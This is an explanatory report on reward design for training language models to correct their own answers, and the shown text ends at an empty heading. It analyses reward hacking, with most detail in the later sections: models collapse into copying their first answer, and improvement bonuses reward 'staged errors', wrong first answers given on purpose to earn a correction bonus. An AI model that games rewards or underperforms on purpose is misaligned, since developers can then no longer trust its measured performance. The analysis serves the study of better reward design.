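# Reward design for training language models to correct themselves

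## What self-correction training is meant to produce, and what a reward can measure

In research on large language models, self-correction means a model revising its own answer. A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from all the text so far. A mistake near the start of a solution therefore tends to carry through to the end. Revising the answer might fix the mistake, but models without special training often replace right answers with wrong ones. Developers therefore try to train the skill. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a reward, a numerical score that a program computes from the model's answers. It is hard to tell how well this score measures the behaviour developers want.

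### Reinforcement learning on a language model

Each round of training starts with a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer. The model generates several answers, which differ because it samples each token at random, and a program scores them. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make answers that scored above a baseline more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

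Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the algorithms that *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) surveys, uses the average score of the answers sampled for the same problem as its baseline. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and two of the model's eight answers are right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong answer is 0.25 below. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes, so a model that never corrects a mistake in its sampled attempts will not learn to do so from a reward for corrections, however large.

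This report calls the scoring program the answer check; many papers call it a verifier. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a reference answer, and in programming it runs unit tests, which are short programs that try the code on known cases. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, define the resulting reward as a fixed amount for a correct answer and zero otherwise. They judge that such rules need little computation and are relatively hard to exploit. However, the score doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

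Most training set-ups also charge the model for drifting. For a problem $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward after the charge is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, typically the same model before training, and $\beta$ sets the price. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model costs about $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. It holds the model near the kind of text it wrote before. As Pan and colleagues report, it has not been enough on its own to stop models from exploiting flaws in a reward.

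### The two-attempt task

The standard exercise for training self-correction has two turns. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the SCoRe method, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first ask a model to solve a problem. They then tell it that its solution may contain an error and ask it to correct any error. The model writes its second attempt with the problem, the first attempt and the instruction in its context.

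In one of their examples, the model must find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. Its first attempt correctly reduced the product to 4·6·8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1 instead of 3. On the second attempt, the model replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3.

During training, the answer check scores these attempts. In use there is no check, and the instruction is the same whether the first attempt was right or wrong, so the model has to judge for itself whether anything needs fixing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this kind of revision, done without outside feedback, "intrinsic self-correction" in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

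Correction with outside feedback is a different task from correction without it, and results from one do not transfer to the other. When a model receives a compiler error, a search result or a person's comment showing that something is wrong, it no longer has to find that out itself. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works well where such feedback is reliable. Even so, models often fail to correct their errors. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark in which models call software tools under complex constraints, models received detailed feedback on their errors, but the highest correction rate was 65.36%, for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's o3 reached only 18.57%. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repairing their own programs, found that 53% of the total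 improvement came from the first retry. When the model saw only a critique, about 38% of the programs that were never fixed stayed unchanged for ten attempts.

Models that write out long reasoning before answering also correct themselves within a single response. In the traces that *ReasoningFlow* (2026) analyses, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84% where the model checked a step and amended it. The two-attempt task is a more structured version of the same activity, in which each attempt ends with a complete answer to score.

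### The behaviour designers want

Written out in full, the aim of self-correction training has more parts than the phrase suggests. The model should

- answer as well as it can at the first attempt;
- notice when that answer contains a real error;
- repair the error;
- leave a right answer alone;
- do all this on problems that were not in its training, and on the mistakes it makes now.

A poor first attempt makes the correction look better, so the need for a good first attempt is easy to overlook. Huang and colleagues re-examined a constrained writing task for which an earlier paper had reported that scores rose from 44.0 to 67.0 after self-correction. The revision instructions had stated the requirements more fully than the original instructions did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original instructions, first attempts scored 81.8, and the same revision procedure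 lowered the score to 75.1. Kamoi and colleagues therefore insist that a fair test of self-correction start from the best initial response the system could have produced.

Noticing an error and repairing it are listed separately because a model can do one without the other. The evidence that Kamoi and colleagues review suggests that the bottleneck is producing reliable feedback on one's own answer, and that acting on good feedback is easier.

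The phrase about current mistakes comes from an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, who trained a model on a fixed collection of wrong first attempts paired with corrections. During training, the model got better at correcting the original model's attempts, including on held-out problems, but substantially worse at correcting its own current first attempts. Training changes the errors a model makes, so the errors in a fixed collection become less representative of its current ones.

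### Four outcomes and the numbers built on them

An answer check marks both attempts at a problem right or wrong, so each problem has four possible outcomes. The table shows a hypothetical model's results on two sets of 100 problems.

| Outcome (first–second attempt) | Harder set | Easier set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong–wrong | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong–right | 10 | 5 |
| Right–right | 54 | 72 |
| Right–wrong | 6 | 8 |
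| Accuracy at first attempt | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy at second attempt | 64% | 77% |
| Net change | +4 points | −3 points |

On the harder set, the model starts with 60 right answers, changes ten wrong answers to right ones and six right answers to wrong ones, and ends with 64. The net gain of four is the number of wrong-to-right changes minus the number of right-to-wrong changes.

Papers report the change rates in two ways that are easy to confuse. Kumar and colleagues divide by all problems, which would give 10% and 6% here. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) divide repairs by the number of initially wrong answers and losses by the number of initially right ones. That gives a repair rate of 25% (ten of 40) and a loss rate of 10% (six of 60). The two methods can give very different figures. Before training, Gemini 1.5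 Flash, the model Kumar and colleagues used, made right-to-wrong changes on 15.8% of all problems in a mathematics test. Its first answers were right on 52.6% of the problems, so it lost 30% of its right answers.

The conditional rates explain why the imaginary model gains on one set and loses on the other. It repairs 25% and spoils 10% on both. With $a$ for accuracy at the first attempt, $c$ for the repair rate and $h$ for the loss rate,

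$$\text{net change} = (1-a)\,c - a\,h$$

which is positive only if $c$ exceeds $h$ multiplied by $a/(1-a)$. The multiplier is 1.5 at 60% accuracy and 4 at 80%. At 95%, as Reitich points out, it reaches 19, and a model that spoils more than one right answer in 19 cannot come out ahead even by repairing every error it made. For a strong model, then, leaving right answers alone matters more than anything it does to wrong ones.

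Net change also doesn't show how many answers the model repaired and how many it lost. On 100 problems, a gain of four points could come from four repairs and no losses, or from 40 repairs and 36 losses. Zhang found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, made 381 repairs and 44 losses on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its score rose by 25.5 points, even though it lost 19.1% of the answers it originally had right.

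Some apparent repairs may only make the same answer readable to the program that marks it. The program has to extract the answer from the model's text first, and it counts an answer it cannot read as wrong. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated changes of answer from changes of readability. In the 12 combinations of model and task where a meaningful share of answers was unreadable, readability accounted for more of the shift in accuracy than changed answers did. They also ran a small check on two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra. Accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points, but the net contribution of changed answers was exactly zero in all five combinations. Llama-3.1-8B began Zhang's test at 17.4% on grade-school arithmetic, which is low enough to suspect that unreadable answers affected that result too.

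### How well models correct themselves when asked

Researchers design rewards for self-correction because prompting alone is not enough. Early papers reported that prompting worked, but Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that several of those successes had relied on reference answers to stop revision as soon as an answer was right, so no right answer could be lost. Under that rule, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On a test of common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round. Huang and colleagues attributed the failure to the models' inability to judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

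Reitich has since used the GPT-4 figures to work out how many individual answers the first round of review could have corrected or made wrong. On a sample of 200 problems, that round took the model from 191 right answers to 183. Only nine answers had been wrong before it, so GPT-4 corrected between zero and nine answers and made between eight and 17 right answers wrong. The published totals are not enough to narrow these ranges further.

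Newer models do better, but their gains vary by task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families and found the largest gains on Boolean satisfiability problems, where finding a solution is hard and checking one is easy. DeepSeek V3.1 went from 78.63% to 92.74%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of these problems. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge where answers are harder to check, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 34.16% to 35.40%. It corrected its answers to 10.56% of the problems but spoiled 9.32%, which is more than a quarter of the answers it had right.

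Zhang's results for 29 open-weight models are more discouraging. A second attempt lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Across 11 models on BoolQ, all five versions of the request to reconsider lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful versions increased the number of correct answers lost by more than the number of wrong answers fixed. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) found that skill at a task and skill at recovering from errors were only partly correlated across ten models, although GPT-5 led on both.

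So training could still help, and Kamoi and colleagues had already noted that fine-tuning on large amounts of data could produce self-correction where prompting had not. The remaining question is what the training should reward.

### What a score over four outcomes leaves out

Designers can compute whether an attempt passed the check, but not whether the model noticed a real error or answered as well as it could. A reward built from such checks is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of the behaviour the designers want. Reward hacking is raising the proxy without producing that behaviour. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. More training does not necessarily reduce reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into small text-based environments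 with a visible reward and a hidden one that tracked the intended goal, and found that reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap between the two.

A self-correction reward that depends only on whether each of two attempts passed the check consists of four numbers, one for each combination of pass and fail. A model's average reward is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the share of problems with that outcome. Two models with the same four shares get the same average reward whatever the numbers are, so this proxy cannot measure any other difference between them.

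On the harder set above, one model tries its best throughout. It gets 60 problems right at first, then repairs ten of its errors and spoils six right answers. A second model could have answered 70 problems correctly at the first attempt, but on ten of these it gives a wrong answer first and the right one second. Those ten wrong answers are staged errors, meaning wrong first attempts on problems the model could have answered correctly. On the other 60 it does the same as the first model. Both models have the same four shares, so they get the same reward whatever values are assigned to the four outcomes. They differ in what they could have answered at the first attempt, which the check doesn't measure.

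Outcomes measure the rest of the list little better. A right–right outcome looks the same whether the model re-examined its answer or copied it. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always switches its answer corrects every error without detecting any. The shares will show the right answers it loses, but it still receives the full reward for its corrections. Shares measured on training problems also cannot distinguish a general skill from memorised answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general problem with such rewards, which reduce a complex aim to a single score and so give very different behaviours the same score. Its example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that both pass a flawed check.

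The four numbers can still be useful. Suppose a right–right outcome earns a higher reward than a wrong–right one. The reward still does not distinguish the two models, but the second would now earn more by answering all 70 problems correctly on the first attempt, and training would push it that way. A reward can therefore discourage a trick without detecting it. But it may encourage another unwanted behaviour instead, such as improving first attempts and then repeating them, which is known as behaviour collapse. The practical test of a set of rewards is which behaviour a model in training will find the easiest way to earn them.

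## Paying for a correct final answer: why models stop correcting

The simplest reward for the two-attempt task gives 1 if the second attempt passes the answer check and 0 if it fails. A common variant scores the first attempt too and adds the two scores. Researchers still use these rewards. The SCoRe baseline in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), for example, gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and only the second attempt counts in its first training stage. Neither version rewards correction itself. Both are meant to teach a model to correct its mistakes as one way to reach a correct final answer, but a model can also reach one by answering correctly the first time and repeating the answer.

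### Two policies, one reward

Suppose two policies, or ways of behaving, each answer 100 training problems twice. The correcting policy gets 60 right on the first attempt, then fixes 30 of its 40 errors without making any right answers wrong, so it ends with 90 right. The repeating policy gets 90 right on the first attempt and gives the same answers on the second. If only second attempts count, both policies score 90 points. If both attempts count, the correcting policy scores 150 and the repeating policy scores 180.

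On these 100 problems the repeating policy is better because it gets the right answer sooner. But it may have done so by memorising the answers to those particular problems. Kumar and colleagues trained on roughly 12,000 mathematics problems for 3,000 updates with a batch size of 512, so the model trained on each problem more than a hundred times. Unlike a memorised answer, a habit of rechecking the arithmetic might help with a new problem.

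Kumar and colleagues compare this to a known difficulty in meta-learning, where a system is trained to learn new tasks from a few examples. If the system can do the training tasks without the examples, it tends to ignore them. In the two-attempt task, the first attempt corresponds to the examples. A model that can already produce the correct answer can earn the reward without checking its first attempt for mistakes.

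In the first version of their paper, they claimed that only correcting generalises to new problems. In the published version, they claim only that correcting is what produces self-correction on new problems, and their results support this narrower claim. When they trained the model on single attempts, its first-attempt accuracy on held-out problems rose from 52.6% to 61.8%, so better first answers did carry over. When they asked that model to look for an error, its second attempts still did harm, lowering accuracy to 59.4%.

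They also give two reasons to expect better results from a model that can correct itself. Revising gives the model more text to work through the problem in, and earlier reinforcement learning research found that policies that take their past attempts into account do especially well in unfamiliar settings. Both arguments are conceptual, and the experiments don't test them separately.

### What happened to Gemini 1.5 Flash

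Kumar and colleagues diagnosed this problem in 2024 using Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Before they trained the model, its accuracy on 500 held-out problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

They first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts instead of earning a reward. In one method, STaR, they sampled many two-attempt responses from the model and kept only those that turned a wrong answer into a right one. In another, Pair-SFT, they took a wrong answer and a right answer to the same problem and joined them as if the right answer were a correction of the wrong one. They also tried each method with extra examples in which both attempts were right.

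| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net change | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right–right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right–right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

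The plain STaR model changed more right answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did. Adding right–right examples nearly stopped this, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With the same addition, the Pair-SFT model changed no answers from right to wrong or wrong to right. The best of the four results was a gain of 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500, and almost all of its advantage over the untrained model came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval, a programming test, the untrained Gemini 1.0 Pro gained 3.0 points by revising its answers, but after Pair-SFT it lost 1.8.

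Kumar and colleagues measured how much the models rewrote by counting the small changes needed to turn one attempt into the next (the edit distance) and dividing by the combined length of the two. A score of 0 means an exact copy. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, while the fine-tuned models often changed nothing. The Pair-SFT model also edited its answers differently on training problems than on new ones, which suggests that it hadn't learned a general way of revising.

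Those models had learned by imitating examples collected in advance. Kumar and colleagues then tried standard reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, rewarding only a correct second attempt. Both attempts improved, and the gap between them stayed much the same. Kumar and colleagues had expected it to widen, because they did not train the first attempt directly. The model quickly learned to keep its first answer more often at the second attempt, which is behaviour collapse.

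The first attempt improved even though it wasn't rewarded, probably because the same parameters produce both attempts. An update that makes a correct solution more probable at the second attempt can also make it more probable at the first.

The untrained model's results also suggest why repetition was so easy to learn. The model got 36.8% of the test problems right on both attempts and corrected a wrong first answer on another 4.6%. If its training attempts were similar, eight of every nine rewarded second attempts followed a first attempt that was already right. Copying its first answers would also have raised its second-attempt accuracy from 41.4% to 52.6% without it learning any mathematics. To gain as much through corrections alone, it would have had to fix a third of its wrong first answers instead of a tenth.

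Kumar and colleagues describe correcting an answer and repeating it as equally good solutions on the training problems. That may be true by the end of training, when either could bring the score close to its maximum. But at the start, if a model's revisions spoil more answers than they fix, repeating the first answer is the better strategy and also easier to learn.

### Later runs with other models

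Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it to answer mathematics problems twice, and the share of second answers that differed from the first fell sharply during training. A model that makes fewer mistakes should change fewer answers, but 38% of this model's first answers on the test were still wrong after training, and the second attempt raised its accuracy only from 62.1% to 64.0%.

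That is still a gain, whereas the untrained model lost 0.8 points at the second attempt. Llama3-8B-Instruct went from losing 2.1 points before training to gaining 2.1 after it. Jiang and colleagues averaged over 32 samples per problem, so these small differences are less likely to be noise than differences from a single run. These models collapsed only partially. In Jiang and colleagues' own method, the model first judges its answer and revises only if it judges the answer wrong. When they made it revise every time, the share of changed answers dropped rapidly again.

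The collapse was closer to complete in a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the plain reward on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, which introduces a training method called Octopus. The model wrote both attempts in one response, separated by a special marker. After fine-tuning to teach it this format, it earned a reward of 1 if the second answer was right and 0 otherwise. The first and second answers had almost identical accuracy throughout training.

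A model's accuracy can stay about the same after self-correction because the model repeats its answers, or because it fixes about as many wrong answers as it changes from right to wrong. Zhang found both on the same set of grade-school problems. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, fixing 27 wrong answers and changing 31 right ones to wrong. OLMo-3-7B had the same 533 right answers before and after. The procedure for OLMo asked it to choose between keeping and changing its answer, and kept the answer if it made no explicit choice. The answer was kept in 1,301 of 1,319 cases.

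For the vision-language models, separate counts by Ding and colleagues suggest that the models mostly repeat their answers. They appended the word "Wait" to responses from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained for long reasoning, to prompt it to recheck them. Only 0.3% of the samples went from wrong to right, and 0.2% went from right to wrong. About a fifth of the original answers were wrong, so the model corrected roughly one error in 67. Appending "Alternatively" produced no corrections. In a separate training run, they used a prompt that encouraged correction, but wrong-to-right changes stayed below 1%.

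Reasoning models mostly confirm their answers too. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight of them on five sets of mathematics problems. They located each point where a model reached a possible answer and checked whether the reasoning that followed changed it. In more than 90% of these later passages, the model reached the same wrong answer again or stayed with a right one. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. The text after the first possible answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

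Some of the eight models had learned through reinforcement learning and others by imitating such models, so the reward may not be the direct cause in every case. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two ordinary models on reasoning that reached either one or six possible answers before stopping. Training on the six-answer reasoning, which was full of rechecking, raised final accuracy by about 4 points more than training on the one-answer reasoning, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later correction.

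### Reward, exploration or starting model

A reward for a correct final answer allows a model to stop correcting itself, but whether it does also depends on the responses it samples during training and on its abilities before training.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that the reward is only part of the cause in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*. They rewarded a model for correct answers, told it to try again after each wrong one and stopped as soon as it was right. Its success rate over several turns was up to 14% higher than that of a model trained on single attempts. Because the model retries only after a wrong answer, copying that answer never earns a reward, and the model has no right answer to lose by changing it. The result shows that rewarding correct answers can teach revision when copying is useless, but not that the same reward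 would teach a model to find its own errors, since the feedback makes the task easier by telling the model when it is wrong.

The same kind of reward can also produce too much correction. *Progress-SQL* (2026) trains models to turn questions into database queries, with feedback between attempts. When late corrections received the same reward as early ones, the model came to rely on long series of corrections and then did much worse in the final test, which allowed only one attempt.

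A model may try repairs too rarely during training for the reward to strengthen them. Suppose 0.3% of responses contain a repair, as in the "Wait" test, and the algorithm samples a group of eight responses per problem. If the rate were the same for every problem, about one in 42 groups would contain a repair. At a rate of 1%, about one in 13 would. Even in those groups, a response that repaired a wrong answer would earn no more than one that repeated a right answer.

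Ding and colleagues addressed the shortage by recombining existing examples. Given eight responses to the same problem, they could pair any first attempt with any second attempt, which gives 64 combinations. They then chose a balanced set of rewarded and unrewarded pairs, and among the rewarded ones they preferred those that went from a wrong answer to a right one. With these examples, the model averaged 71.7 across seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4 without them and 68.6 with random combinations. So the kind of example mattered more than the number. However, all three runs also used a different reward and left some first attempts out of the update, so they don't show whether extra examples alone would make the plain reward work.

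Ordinary training on single attempts can reduce exploration. Liu and colleagues asked several models the same questions over repeated turns and counted the distinct answers. After reinforcement learning, the share of distinct answers was lower in every model, falling from 78.0% to 65.7% in one with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion. When their own model trained on single attempts failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times in nearly 70% of cases.

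They explain this with a simple bound. If a model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$ with probability $q(y \mid x)$, the chance that two independent attempts agree is

$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)^2 \;\ge\; e^{-H(q)}$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. With four equally likely answers, two attempts agree 25% of the time. If one answer has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, they agree 82% of the time. Training that concentrates probability on one answer therefore makes repetition more common, even if the model solves the problem afresh each time and never looks at its first attempt.

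The starting model determines which behaviours the reward can strengthen. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two small models identical training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Both began with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. After fine-tuning on examples of these habits, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen under the same reward. Examples with wrong solutions worked equally well, but meaningless filler of the same length brought no improvement. Countdown answers are easy to check with arithmetic, so the habit of checking may help more there than on most problems.

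*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar failure in Korean. Reinforcement learning did not teach models that reasoned poorly in Korean to correct themselves in the language. The models were tested on problems paired with wrong solutions.

Many models already have some ability to correct errors, which training can build on. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model tested recovered from at least some errors that the researchers inserted into its reasoning, including models with no advertised training in self-correction. But an inserted error may be easier to notice than a mistake the model made itself. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives three examples of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checking or revising its own work after reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning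 beforehand. The examples show that such behaviour can emerge, but not how often. The reward also included a term for length, so this wasn't a test of rewarding correctness alone.

Some models may start with a tendency to copy. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures how the probability of a failed action changes once the action and its failure are in the model's context. Seeing the failure should make the action less likely, but the model can also copy the action from its context, and in small models this second effect can be stronger. The study is about agents calling tools, but a model correcting itself likewise has its first attempt in context.

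The starting model also determines whether copying the first answer earns more reward than revising it. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B gained 27.6 points from its second attempt when Zhang tested it on Corr2Cause, a set of problems about cause and effect. It would lose that gain if it began training on those problems by copying its first answers. The plain reward should therefore be safer for such a model than it was for Gemini 1.5 Flash, at least until first attempts leave little to correct.

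Kumar and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the reward from that of the starting model. The first stage of their method trains the model's second attempts while keeping its first attempts close to the original model's. The second stage trains both attempts, with a bonus for improvement. With the full method, accuracy rose 4.4 points between attempts. Without the bonus, the second stage rewarded only correct answers, but it started from a model already trained to revise, and the gain was 2.6 points. With the bonus but without the first stage, the gain was 2.2 points. Each reduced version trailed the full method by about ten problems out of 500, too few to show which part matters more. The results do suggest that rewarding only correct answers can preserve some self-correction if the model has already learned to revise.

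The benefit of the full method also varied between models when Jiang and colleagues built their own version of it. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the full method gained 2.0 points between attempts, compared with 1.9 for plain two-attempt training. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full method gained an average of 2.6 points across four benchmarks, compared with 1.1 for plain two-attempt training.

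## Paying for improvement between attempts: why models stage errors

A reward for correct answers is the same whether a model fixes a mistake or avoids it, so the model can stop correcting itself without losing reward. To change this, several research groups have added an improvement bonus, an extra reward proportional to the second attempt's score minus the first's. If the bonus is large enough, a model gets more reward for correcting its answers than for repeating them. But a model can also increase the bonus by making its first attempt worse, which is much easier than making its second attempt better.

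### The bonus in SCoRe

Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores of the first and second attempts, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In SCoRe's second training stage, Kumar and colleagues reward both attempts and add

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

to the second attempt's reward, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. They recommend a value above 1 and used 10. The second attempt therefore earns 11 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one and nothing for another wrong one. Changing a right answer to a wrong one costs 10.

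In the previous section's example of 100 problems, the repeating policy got 90 right on both attempts and earned 180 points, while the correcting policy got 60 right, then 90, and earned 150. The bonus raises the correcting policy's total to 450 and leaves the repeating policy's at 180.

Kumar and colleagues' method outperformed every earlier method they tested. On MATH, the trained Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.0% right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts, so the net change improved by 15.6 points. Most of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after. Wrong-to-right changes rose only from 4.6% to 5.8% of problems, but the trained model had fewer first-attempt errors to fix, and it fixed 14.5% of them, compared with about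 10% before training.

The model did learn to make more repairs on programming problems. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of problems, MBPP, and tested it on another, HumanEval. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, whereas the untrained model's rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. Training nearly doubled the share of problems the model changed from wrong to right, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

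Revising solutions also used computing time better than sampling more of them. With a budget of 32 solutions per mathematics problem, a majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16 solutions, revising each one and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the bonus. A model trained without it matched the full method's 60.0% on the first attempt and still reached 62.6% on the second.

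### Adding up the whole exchange

To see which behaviour a bonus favours overall, add up the rewards for both attempts. For SCoRe, leaving out the KL penalty, the total is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

If $\alpha$ is above 1, the first term is negative, so a right first attempt lowers the total reward. With $\alpha = 10$, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 11, while two right attempts earn 2. At $\alpha = 1$, both earn 2. Kumar and colleagues advise setting $\alpha$ above 1, where a wrong first attempt followed by a right second one earns the most.

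Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, use a similar reward in CoCoS, a method for training models with about a billion parameters to correct their own programs. Their reward for the whole exchange is

$$(r_2 - r_1) + \gamma\,r_1 = r_2 - (1-\gamma)\,r_1$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that they set to 0.5. In their version each score is the share of unit tests a program passes, but the incentives are easiest to see if a program either passes or fails.

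Ding and colleagues tested another reward of this kind, which Wan and colleagues had proposed in 2025 for vision-language models. It gives 1.0 for wrong–right, 0.75 for right–right, 0 for wrong–wrong and −0.25 for right–wrong. All four values follow from a single formula, $r_2 - 0.25\,r_1$.

So all three rewards have the form $r_2 - k\,r_1$, once SCoRe's is divided by 11 to put it on the same scale. The table also includes the plain reward for a correct second attempt, where $k$ is 0, and CoCoS with $\gamma$ set to 0, which rewards only the difference between attempts.

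| Reward | Wrong–right | Right–right | Wrong–wrong | Right–wrong | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wan and colleagues' reward | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| CoCoS, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| SCoRe, $\alpha = 10$, divided by 11 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.82 | 0.82 |
| CoCoS, $\gamma = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In a reward of this form, $k$ is both the penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one, which designers want, and the extra reward a model gets for being wrong first. Raising the penalty therefore also raises the extra reward.

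### What a staged error earns

Suppose a model knows the answers to 70% of the training problems and cannot solve the rest, even on a second try. If it answers normally and then repeats itself, it earns the right–right payment on 70% of problems. If it instead gives a wrong answer first every time, and its best answer second, it earns the wrong–right payment on the same 70%. Staging errors therefore gains

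$$0.7 \times (\text{wrong–right} - \text{right–right})$$

per problem. Under Wan and colleagues' reward, the average rises from 0.525 to 0.7, a gain of 0.175. Under CoCoS with $\gamma = 0.5$ it doubles, from 0.35 to 0.7. Under SCoRe's reward, on its original scale, it rises from 1.4 to 7.7. The ordinary KL penalty is far too small to cancel a gain of that size. At the price Kumar and colleagues used, an answer that has become a million times as probable as before costs about 0.14.

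The model can stage errors without knowing which problems it can solve, because its first attempt at the others would have been wrong anyway. Real correction is much harder, because the model has to find an error and then fix it. A model that answered normally would have to fix 58% of its errors, without changing any right answers to wrong ones, to get as much reward as the staging model under Wan and colleagues' scheme. The model Kumar and colleagues trained fixed 14.5%.

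A staged wrong answer in the context might mislead the second attempt, but the drop in accuracy would have to be large to outweigh the gain from staging. Giving up a first-attempt accuracy of 70% gains $0.7k$, so staging increases the total reward as long as it lowers second-attempt accuracy by less than $0.7k$. That limit is 17.5 percentage points for Wan and colleagues' reward, 35 for CoCoS and 57 for SCoRe.

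Training can strengthen staged errors only if something like them first happens by chance. Suppose a model samples eight responses to an easy problem. Seven are right on both attempts, and one is wrong on the first and right on the second. Under Wan and colleagues' reward, the seven get 0.75 each and the corrected response gets 1. The average is about 0.78, so the corrected response scores above average and the other seven score below it. If the update covers the first attempt, it makes the initial error more likely and the right first answers less likely.

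A smaller $k$ doesn't necessarily help, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores. A group with only two different scores gives the same result whether they are 0.25 apart or nine apart. On problems where every second attempt is right, even a slight preference for wrong–right exchanges therefore produces as large an update as a strong one.

### Potential-based shaping

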